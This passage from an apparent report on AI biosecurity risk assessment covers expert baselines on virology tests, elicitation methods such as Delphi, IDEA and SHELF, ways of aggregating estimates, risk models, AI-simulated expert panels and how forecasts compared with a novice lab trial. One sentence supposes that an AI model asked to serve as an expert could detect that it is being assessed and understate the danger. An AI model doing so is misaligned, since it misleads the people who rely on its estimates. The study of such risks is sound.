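| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The large difference between novices with AI and novices without it is good evidence of uplift on written questions. The comparison with experts is weaker evidence, because novices answered only 60 of the virology questions and their lead over the experts there was about three questions. Novices could also spend up to 90 minutes on each question, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes and couldn't use AI or ask colleagues. Nobody measured how experts would do with the same models and the same time.

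The novices' scores came mostly from the AI models they consulted. On the molecular biology test, the models alone averaged 49.2%, almost twice the average of the novices who used them. A film graduate who scores 28% on a virology test by consulting a chatbot doesn't have a virologist's expertise, and probably couldn't grade the chatbot's advice.

### What a low expert score means

The experts' 22% score does show that a single virologist, working alone for half an hour, often fails to reproduce the answer that a few colleagues agreed on. SecureBio was surprised by how often this happened. A model that scores much higher could be very useful to someone with a failed experiment and nobody to ask.

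The score doesn't show that virologists are bad at virology, because in a real laboratory they would ask colleagues, look at the samples again and try something else the next day. Scores also depend heavily on the test's difficulty and format. AI Frontiers gives average expert scores of 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, though both test whether people can troubleshoot laboratory methods. So an organiser shouldn't reject a candidate for scoring 22%, and should compare candidates only with others who answered the same questions.

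A baseline can also be too low because the experts were tired, badly paid or short of time. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that this could lead assessors to overstate a model's risk. Assessors can also make the opposite mistake and treat any model that scores below the baseline as safe. A virologist with an average score of 22% may still have enough skill to cause serious harm, so a model with a lower score could be dangerous too.

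### False credentials and borrowed answers

No one seems to have published a count of how often people invent credentials to get this kind of work. Checking credentials takes little effort compared with the harm a bad panel could do. An organiser can ask the university to confirm a degree and contact referees through their institution instead of at an address the candidate supplied. For a technician without publications, a former head of laboratory can confirm what the person did at the bench. The organiser can also talk live with the candidate about an experiment that failed, and ask follow-up questions about what they saw and tried next. This is harder to prepare for than questions about a CV, though someone who can talk fluently about the field without having worked in it might still get through.

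Stopping real experts from using AI to answer is harder. Experts who score 22% on a test have an obvious temptation to copy a model that scores about 61%. If a fifth of them secretly did so, the experts' average would rise to about 30% (0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 61), and the model's lead would look smaller than it is. A grader who asks one model to judge another causes a worse problem, because part of the panel's expert opinion then comes from a model.

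Zhang and colleagues gave the tests code names and recorded every request to the AI models on their own platform. They admit that participants could have used AI elsewhere, but considered it unlikely because most of those answering written questions were staff working in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for a high score. But experts without a bonus may not try very hard, and McCaslin and colleagues' example of good practice includes bonuses of up to $200. It is probably safest to pay bonuses only when someone supervises the test.

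Organisers can also give the questions to several current models beforehand and keep their answers. A candidate who makes the same unusual mistakes as a model deserves a follow-up interview but not an accusation, because the mistakes may come from a misleading paper that the candidate read and the model was trained on. Confidence doesn't help distinguish real expertise from borrowed answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices were more confident with AI, but even when they said they were 100% sure, they averaged only about 45%.

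### What evaluators should report

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, after consulting 23 experts. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. The table summarises the criteria that concern experts.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the answer key, unless the test is public and unchanged | Qualifications and employer | Whether anyone checked the answers, and how |
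| People who grade answers | Qualifications and employer | How many there were and how the evaluator recruited them |
| Grading | Instructions, and whether graders knew who or what wrote each answer | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between graders | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic |
| Experts in the baseline | Number, field, and education or experience | Recruitment, including any likely bias |
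| Baseline scores | Average or similar figure | Margin of error, and any differences from the model's test |
| Baseline conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, time actually spent, and any sign that people broke the rules |

An evaluator who doesn't use a human baseline has to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. The model report itself has to include all of this, even if somebody else ran the baseline and published the details. A report that says only that "experts scored 22%" doesn't meet the minimum, because a reader can't tell how many experts there were, how qualified they were, or how much time they had.

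STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could get full credit for honestly describing a poor panel. The baseline criteria also don't cover how the evaluator verified people's qualifications. An evaluator can easily add a sentence on this to its report, and another on what it did to stop experts from using AI.

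## Collecting and combining expert judgements

Qualified experts can still produce a poor estimate. They may interpret the question slightly differently or defer to the most senior person present, and averaging their estimates can hide a disagreement that readers need to know about. Structured expert elicitation is mostly a set of precautions against these problems.

### The procedure

The organiser should start by writing a question that specifies who is acting, what resources they have, what counts as success and how long they have. "How much would this model help a novice?" specifies none of these. A better version is "Of 100 second-year biology students working alone in a teaching laboratory with this model and the internet, how many would finish this harmless procedure within eight weeks?" If two virologists answer the second question differently, they probably disagree about the students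 or the model rather than about what "help" means.

Experts also need to know what to assume when they make an estimate. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared human panels with panels of AI models and traced a systematic gap in a ransomware study to ambiguity about what the estimate should assume. The answers became consistent after the question was reworded. An organiser can catch some of these problems early by asking two or three people outside the panel to explain in their own words what they think they are estimating.

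Everyone on the panel then gets the same evidence pack. It should contain the relevant test scores with their expert baselines, the results of trials with beginners, any historical cases, and the best evidence on each side. Domain experts also need a briefing on current AI systems, because a chemist who last tried a chatbot in 2024 is imagining a much weaker product. The briefing should name the models and the date, show good and bad answers, and explain whether the models can search the web or run programs. Experts will probably learn more from an hour of using the model than from another ten pages of briefing. The pack should leave out the organiser's estimate, since people tend to stay close to the first number they see.

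Experts then practise stating probabilities, which many scientists rarely do. The difference between 0.1% and 1% can feel small although it is tenfold. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. It warns that such estimates were probably very unreliable, partly because nobody had calibrated the participants beforehand. Half an hour of questions with known answers and immediate feedback would help. It also helps to restate small probabilities as frequencies. An expert who says 0.1% a year should be comfortable with "once in a thousand years like the next one".

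The experts then write down their first estimates in private, each with a range and a reason. The estimates are private because people defer to high-status colleagues, and Burgman and colleagues found that status is a very poor predictor of accuracy.

In the discussion, a facilitator shows all the estimates without names and asks for the reasons behind the highest and lowest. Evidence is the most useful contribution. A text published by the National Academies cites a 1992 recommendation to ask experts for their evidence instead of their opinions about an unknown number, and to build the risk analysis on that evidence. If someone answers 5% because a similar procedure failed in 19 of their last 20 attempts, the others can ask how similar it was, but if the person says only that 5% feels right, the others have little to examine.

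After the discussion, the experts revise their estimates in private, so they can change their minds without embarrassment or keep an unpopular view without an argument. The organiser combines the final estimates using a rule chosen before anyone saw them. The published report should give the exact question, every final estimate with the expert's field but not their name, the main reasons for high and low estimates, and the combined figure. Readers can then see whether a combined figure of 1% came from ten people who all said about 1% or from a panel split between 0.01% and 10%.

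### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

Three common methods put these steps together differently. IDEA is short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and SHELF is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Sheffield (SHELF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How experts exchange views | In writing, without names, over two or more rounds | In an open discussion between two private estimates | In a meeting with a trained facilitator, after private estimates |
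| Who gives the final answer | Each expert | Each expert | The group |
| How the organiser combines answers | Median or mean | Usually the mean | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Main weakness | Slow, and people drop out | Confident speakers can sway others | Can conceal disagreement |

Delphi gives the most protection against group pressure. According to *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), it avoids the group dynamics that can lead a small panel to a "false consensus", but takes considerable time. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. An AI company may release another model before the study ends.

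Delphi studies also often lose people between rounds. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, the study of biosecurity specialists in German-speaking countries, aimed for a panel of 8 to 20 and asked participants to refer others, partly for this reason. Drop-out can look like agreement. If the two people with the highest estimates leave after the first round, the remaining answers will be closer together even if nobody has changed their mind.

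The Delphi method suits experts who live far apart or who wouldn't openly contradict a colleague or employer. It also works for questions without a numerical answer. *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017) used a modified Delphi to ask US biosecurity and biodefence experts which principles and safeguards should govern research on biological threats.

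IDEA keeps the private estimates but lets experts talk to each other between their first and revised estimates. They usually give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, which discourages them from picking a number and drawing a narrow range around it. A panel could make its first estimates on Monday, hold a call on Wednesday and revise on Friday, so IDEA is the most practical of the three for an assessment shortly before a model's release.

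In the Sheffield method, the experts also make their first estimates privately, but they then agree on a single probability distribution, which gives a probability for every possible range of values. The facilitator asks what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so the experts can accept the result without giving up their own opinions. The method suits a few important quantities when everyone can meet for a day or two and someone needs a single distribution to put into a model. It is less suitable when the experts' disagreement is important, as it often is with AI misuse, unless the organiser also publishes the private estimates.

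### Five experts and three different averages

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a particular kind of attack in the next year, and after discussion their answers are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%.

The median is the middle answer, 0.3%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 11.41 / 5 ≈ 2.3%. The third option, the geometric mean of the odds, takes a little more work. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. The organiser multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

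(0.00010001 × 0.001001 × 0.003009 × 0.010101 × 0.11111)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0032

Converting back to a probability gives 0.0032 / 1.0032 ≈ 0.32%.

The mean is about seven times the other two figures, and one expert's answer accounts for 88% of it. The table shows what happens if a single expert changes their answer.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.32% |
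| Highest answer is 50% instead of 10% | 0.3% | 10.3% | 0.49% |
| Lowest answer is 0.0001% instead of 0.01% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

The median is the safest choice if some answers may be careless, mistyped or deliberately extreme, because no single expert can move it far. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it. If the two highest answers were both 90%, the median would still be 0.3%.

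The mean is the right choice if one of the five experts is correct and nobody knows which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the overall probability is the mean. This also makes it a natural choice for calculating expected harm, since even a small chance that the danger is high adds a lot to the total. However, an expert who has strong evidence that the attack is nearly impossible lowers the mean barely more than one who thinks it merely unlikely.

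The geometric mean of the odds makes most sense if all five experts have similar knowledge and their estimates are about as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about the same size as the step from 1% to 10%, which is how many people think about rare events. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero, whatever the other experts answer.

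Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single values and the median for skewed distributions. That is a reasonable default, but the choice of rule can determine the outcome. If a company has promised to add safeguards when the risk reaches 1%, it would have to add them here under the mean but not under the other two figures. An organiser who chooses the rule after seeing the answers is therefore effectively deciding whether the company must add safeguards.

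Now suppose that the expert who said 10% is the only weapons specialist, and the other four are virologists. If we use the median or the geometric mean, the four virologists outweigh the only person who has studied how weapons programmes work. But the specialist isn't necessarily right. In the Amazon and Nemesys study, the operational experts gave much higher estimates for biology than the scientists did, probably because they overlooked scientific obstacles.

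The facilitator should first check that the specialist answered the same question as the virologists. If the specialist meant 10% over the next ten years, that is about 1% a year, which would bring the mean down to about 0.5%. If the specialist did mean one year, the facilitator should find out why the estimate is so much higher than the virologists'. The reason may be a fact the virologists didn't know, in which case they can revise their answers. Otherwise it is better to split the question, so that the specialist estimates the parts about weapons and the virologists estimate the parts about viruses.

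Giving the specialist extra weight is less satisfactory. With half the total weight on the specialist and an eighth on each virologist, the mean rises to 5.2% and the geometric mean of the odds to 1.2%, but nothing in the answers justifies giving the specialist a half rather than a third. Performance on seed questions could be used to set the weight, although questions about laboratory work wouldn't test what the specialist knows. If there is time, consulting a second and third weapons specialist would be far more informative than any formula. If there isn't, the report should state that four virologists answered 1% or less and the only weapons specialist answered 10%.

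### The 2015 study of the bioweapons threat

Real panels can disagree even more than these five. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015, in *Science*) reports the best-known example. The US government had paused funding for some influenza research until it could weigh the risks and benefits, which required some idea of how likely a biological attack was.

*Risk* (2015), a repost of an Ars Technica summary, describes a Delphi study in which researchers asked 59 participants for the chance of a biological weapons attack affecting at least 100 people within ten years. The participants included current and former US officials, academics and people from industry, with backgrounds in biology, medicine, public health, national security and international affairs. Their answers ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%.

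An answer of 100% means the attack is certain, which nobody could have known. At least one participant was probably using the scale to express serious concern, and some practice with probabilities might have changed the answer. If the answers had been combined using the geometric mean of the odds, a single 100% would have made the combined figure 100%, because certainty has infinite odds.

Participants with a background in biology gave lower estimates than the others, possibly because they knew more about what goes wrong in a laboratory. But biologists also had a stake in the answer, since a high estimate could have supported restrictions on research. The published difference is consistent with both explanations.

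Baby boomers were also more likely than members of Generation X or millennials to give a high estimate. Age could be a proxy for experience, type of job, or having worked through the 2001 anthrax letters. Whatever the reason, the average depended on who was invited. If, for example, biologists had averaged 40% and everyone else 70% (invented figures), a panel that was half biologists would have averaged 55%, and one that was four-fifths biologists would have averaged 46%.

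The participants also thought that a covert attack, by a state or another group, was more likely than an open attack by a state, and that religious extremists were the most likely attackers. Policymakers could use this ranking even if they did not trust the 57.5% figure, because people who use a scale differently can still agree on an order.

### Turning a test score into a risk estimate

The 2015 panel estimated the whole risk in one step. For an AI model, assessors also need to know how much a particular test result changes the risk. Righetti (2025) tries to calculate this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. The report considers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately.

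Righetti multiplies six numbers: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who could carry out the rest without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The model has separate figures for biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience, for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and for everyone else. Righetti based them on historical cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

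He then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In one, a controlled trial, the system raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task from 1% to 11%. In the other, judges rate graduates' AI-assisted plans as satisfactory. The trial of novices by Hong and colleagues found no such rise, although it used different tasks and models from mid-2025.

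With both tests passed, Righetti's estimate of the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. But the trial would measure only one of the numbers that change, the graduates' success rate. Righetti also assumes that the AI system would double the PhD biologists' success rate, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make people without a PhD twice as likely to try. Multiplying his central values while changing only the graduates' success rate raises the annual chance threefold, from about 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest of the sevenfold increase comes from judgements about side effects of the AI system. Those judgements are plausible, but a reader who sees only the headline estimate could think that the test result alone accounts for the whole increase.

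(The calculation treats the third number as a success rate, as most of Righetti's text does. His tables label it as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, which is the opposite. This is exactly the kind of ambiguity that a trial run of the questions can catch.)

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti chose experts he could reach, but deliberately included people with different published views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the forecasters, and Righetti did not know their opinions when they were chosen. Reviewers were asked to spend about five hours each. The experts received $1,000 each and the forecasters $400 each, so the panel cost $8,000.

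The experts first gave a low and a high value for each of the model's inputs. The software then showed them the estimate these values implied, and they could give a different final estimate if it looked wrong. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's answers and reasons and could revise their own answers.

| Median estimate | Annual chance now | Annual chance if AI passes both tests | Expected deaths a year, now and then |
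|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 and 14,000 |
| Six subject experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 and 7,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 and 8,000 |

The brackets show the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The three rows are fairly similar, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's own estimates and reasoning. He acknowledges that he gave them more information at the risk of anchoring them to his numbers. A panel given the evidence without the estimates would have been a better check.

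The medians also hide much of the disagreement. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. Righetti combined the ranges by taking the median of the low values and the median of the high values. If three experts give ranges of 0.01–0.03%, 0.1–0.3% and 1–3%, the combined range is 0.1–0.3%, even though two of the three think the answer is probably outside it. Righetti did publish the individual ranges as a chart.

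Medians for separate questions may also be inconsistent with each other, because a different expert may be in the middle on each question. The subject experts' median probability triples, for example, while their median for expected deaths rises by only 40%.

These numbers also shouldn't be compared with the 57.5% from 2015, because the two cover different events. The earlier panel considered any biological attack affecting 100 people, while Righetti's figures cover only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 and are caused by one narrow group of attackers. If the risk is the same every year, 57.5% over ten years is about 8% a year, more than fifty times Righetti's starting figure.

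### SaferAI's panels and simulations

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method developed by SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. It has six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into quantities, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as test scores, estimate how the quantities change with those indicators, and combine the estimates. Panels of experts follow the IDEA protocol and give a most likely value and a range for each quantity.

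Experts can link a test score to a risk by answering conditional questions. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz describe, cybersecurity experts looked at five test problems of increasing difficulty. For each problem, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated how likely someone using that model would be to develop working malware, compared with 25% for someone without AI. Assessors can then use a new model's test results to find the matching estimate. This works only if the experts were right about how the test problems relate to real attacks.

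Murray and colleagues combine the quantities with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the same calculation thousands of times with different inputs. Suppose the damage from one type of cyberattack depends on the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds, and the cost of a success. The first run might draw 12 attempts, a 4% chance and a cost of $3 million from the experts' ranges, giving expected damage of $1.44 million. The second might draw 30 attempts, 10% and $20 million, giving $60 million. After all the runs, the organiser can see how often the expected damage exceeded any given amount. Because the simulation draws from different experts' answers, disagreement among them produces a wider range of results, whereas using the median of their ranges might hide it.

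The simulation doesn't correct a poor model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that most current models treat their quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack will probably be good at others. If the computer draws each value separately, it will rarely draw high values for everything at once, so the worst outcomes will look less likely than they are. The work of correcting this grows quickly, since five quantities have ten pairs that could be related and ten quantities have 45.

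The method also needs many experts. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), four cybersecurity experts helped develop nine scenarios, but a Delphi panel of nine experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario. AI models supplied estimates on a larger scale, and a single expert checked all of those values for implausible ones. One person can catch obvious mistakes this way, but probably not a consistent bias that makes every value somewhat too high.

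Anterola and colleagues observe that cybersecurity researchers can compare their estimates with reported breaches, but nobody can validate estimates of sophisticated biological attacks that have never happened. They know of no published elicitation for biology that covers every stage separately, measures change from a clear baseline and has support across companies. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act, with SaferAI responsible for risk modelling.

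### Domain experts, forecasters or AI models

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance discussed the shortage of experts, among other subjects. Participants considered three possible sources of estimates.

They thought that domain experts give the most valid answers but are scarce, especially those who also understand AI. Some said that only people with both kinds of knowledge can give meaningful estimates. That would leave very few candidates, but a good briefing should loosen the requirement. Jackson and colleagues also expect practical knowledge of AI to become more common.

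Superforecasters are easier to recruit and are used to stating probabilities. The workshop left open whether they can judge technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put questions about AI and epidemics to 46 experts and 22 top forecasters, so the two groups can be compared. Forecasters seem most useful for the parts of a question where they can start from past data, such as how often people with a certain background commit serious violence.

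The third source is AI models that play the part of experts. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different professional roles, had each one privately give estimates and explain them, and used another copy as the facilitator. Such a panel is cheap enough to run for hundreds of estimates. Researchers can also rerun it without one piece of evidence to see how much the answer depended on it, or rerun it when a new model comes out, whereas a human panel would rarely agree to repeat the exercise.

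The panels did well on questions with known answers. When they predicted how often various AI agents would succeed on three cybersecurity tests, the two leading models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, two on cybersecurity and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The models were from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

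But the panels did well on the cybersecurity tests largely because they recognised the agents. When the researchers hid the names of both agents and tests, the correlation between predictions and results was weak on one test and negative on the other two. Knowing which AI agents are good is useful, but it doesn't mean a panel knows how often an untrained person ruins a cell culture. The panels' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. The panels differed most from human panels on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain.

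Some workshop participants were wary of simulated experts because the approach is new and has little empirical validation, though there was also a strong desire to test it. In their report, Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the simulated expert is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Suppose a published laboratory method usually fails, but researchers who couldn't repeat it never reported that. An AI model trained on the published papers may recommend the method to a novice, and a simulated expert trained on the same papers may then rate the advice as good. Together, these errors would make the estimate of uplift too high. The estimate could also be too low if a model detects that it is part of a safety assessment and understates the danger. Using another company's model helps only partly, because companies train their models on much of the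 same text.

Five simulated experts also don't provide five independent opinions. If the underlying model is wrong about something, all five will probably be wrong too, so their agreement is weak evidence. Jackson and colleagues add that officials may trust AI estimates less than equally accurate human ones. They favour combining AI estimates with human oversight. Some co-authors work at SaferAI, which already uses AI estimators, but the report lists the objections in detail.

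Combining an AI panel with human experts works best if the humans don't see the AI panel's answers before giving their own. Suppose a model of an attack has 90 quantities. An AI panel could estimate all of them, while domain experts independently estimate 15 chosen at random and any others that strongly affect the result. If the two panels are close on the random 15, the organiser has some reason to trust the AI panel on the rest. If the AI panel is consistently higher or lower, the experts should find out why before anyone uses its numbers. If the domain experts disagree widely among themselves, agreement with their average is only weak evidence that the AI panel is accurate.

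## How domain experts' predictions compared with results

Nobody can check most estimates of the chance of an AI-assisted attack, because the attacks haven't happened. But researchers have been able to check domain experts' predictions of when AI models would match virologists on a written test, and of how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory with and without AI. On the whole, the models matched virologists sooner than the experts had predicted, and fewer beginners succeeded.

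### A test result that came five years early

The prediction about the written test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025). The experts were unusually well qualified. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, EBRC members, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. The institute reports that 78% had a doctorate. 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only.

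The researchers asked for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. They then considered 13 things that AI might become able to do. When they assumed that an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, their median estimate rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

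Most participants thought AI would match the top team only after 2030. When the researchers and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The domain experts and the superforecasters had both expected the capabilities in the survey to take until about 2030. They misjudged the speed of AI progress, and neither a biology degree nor a good record in geopolitical forecasting does much to prevent that mistake.

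The two risk estimates are much harder to check. Even if the true risk were 1.5%, there would be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic in 2028, so a year without one would be only weak evidence for 0.3% over 1.5%.

### Forecasts for the trial of novices

The best check on experts' views of laboratory work is the trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete three core tasks without instructions for the science. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI. The AI group had four hours of training in using the models and could use versions without the usual safety filters. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three tasks (6.6%), as did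 four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table also includes the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
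| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The medians of the other 30 respondents, who were biosecurity experts, fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

After consulting experts and running pilot tests, the trial's designers were too optimistic about how many participants would succeed, and concluded that about 75 people per group would be enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Dropouts explain little of the shortfall in success rates. Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions and counted as failures, but excluding them would raise the rates to at most 7.8% and 6.3%.

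The trial shows that all the groups' forecasts for novices with AI were too high. The 95% confidence interval around the 5.2% success rate runs from roughly 1% to 13%, which excludes the lowest forecast, the superforecasters' 16%. The trial gives a much less precise estimate of how much AI helped. The interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

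The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model, and their best estimate for the core sequence was also 1.3. That estimate is very uncertain, and the ratio of a group's median forecasts may not match any one member's opinion. Still, the virologists' error seems to have been mostly about how well untrained people do in a laboratory, and they were not obviously worse than the superforecasters at judging how much AI adds.

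### Whether the superforecasters were really better

The superforecasters' medians were closer to both results, but the groups were small and people within each group disagreed. Parry and colleagues therefore compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the domain experts. For each comparison they calculated a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the groups didn't really differ.

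| Comparison | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | p = 0.179 | p = 0.065 |
| Superforecasters and all domain experts | p = 0.727 | p = 0.239 |

None of the four values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The superforecasters' median was 8% and the domain experts' was 20%, yet the value for that comparison was 0.727, probably because the test compares averages. A few very high guesses can raise a group's average without moving its median.

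Parry and colleagues also drew many random samples from the answers they had collected, a method called bootstrapping, to see how often the order of the groups changed. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The researchers call this order robust, but it remains quite uncertain because up to a quarter of the samples gave a different one.

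The researchers then scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards ranges for being narrow and for containing the correct answer. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If a person's group had no bearing on their score, the chance of finding no virologist among the top 15 would be about 1.5%. This is stronger evidence than the p-values in the table, but the researchers say the choice of a fifth was arbitrary. People who look for patterns after seeing the results also often find some by chance.

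The five biosecurity experts in the top fifth beat at least 20 of the 30 superforecasters, so an organiser who recruited only superforecasters would have missed five of the best performers.

A bigger limitation is that the 12 questions were about one trial, in which success was much rarer than most people expected. Someone who assumes that ambitious projects usually fail would have scored well without knowing any biology, but would have ranked near the bottom in a trial where beginners did surprisingly well.

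### How experts could be wrong in both directions

The experts underrated the models and overrated the novices. These errors are consistent because the two predictions were about different things. A written test measures how well a model answers questions that an expert has stated clearly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and helped run the trial, points out that the trial measured a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it.

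*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found that AI models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. A doctor who knew only the first figure would probably have greatly overestimated how well the public would do.

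In biology, novices gain more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a 3.4-fold increase. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. One exception was a set of long virology questions, on which novices with AI did no better than those without it. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that the model would have helped mainly by finding it.

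The novices in the laboratory trial often struggled to get good advice. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, though people who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture. A reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models did. Virologists who imagined the answers they would get from a model would have missed the difficulty novices had in getting good advice.

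The virologists' 30% forecast for novices without AI needs another explanation, since no model was involved. The virologists may have been thinking of their own students, who have someone to ask when an experiment fails. They may also have forgotten how hard the work was when they started. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations. Experts also didn't overrate novices at everything, since cell culture proved easier than expected.

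People can also make mistakes when they combine the tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Core task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |

Multiplying the three figures for the internet group gives about 1.2%, but the actual success rate was 6.6% because the tasks weren't independent. Nobody could attempt the third task without passing cell culture, and people who did well at one task were more likely to do well at another. Five of the roughly nine people in the internet group who completed the third task had also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group. Experts who estimate the chance of success at each stage therefore need to assume that the earlier stages succeeded.

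The participants also misjudged AI. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The experts who expected AI to help may have been right that it would, but wrong about how much it would help a beginner.

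Domain experts still disagree about what the trial means for security. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on would-be attackers' inexperience. The trial's low success rates are some evidence against this argument, especially as participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined person could keep trying for longer.

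### How the results changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The fifth of respondents who predicted the trial most accurately had a slightly lower median, 0.18%, but this difference is tiny compared with the disagreement within the whole group.

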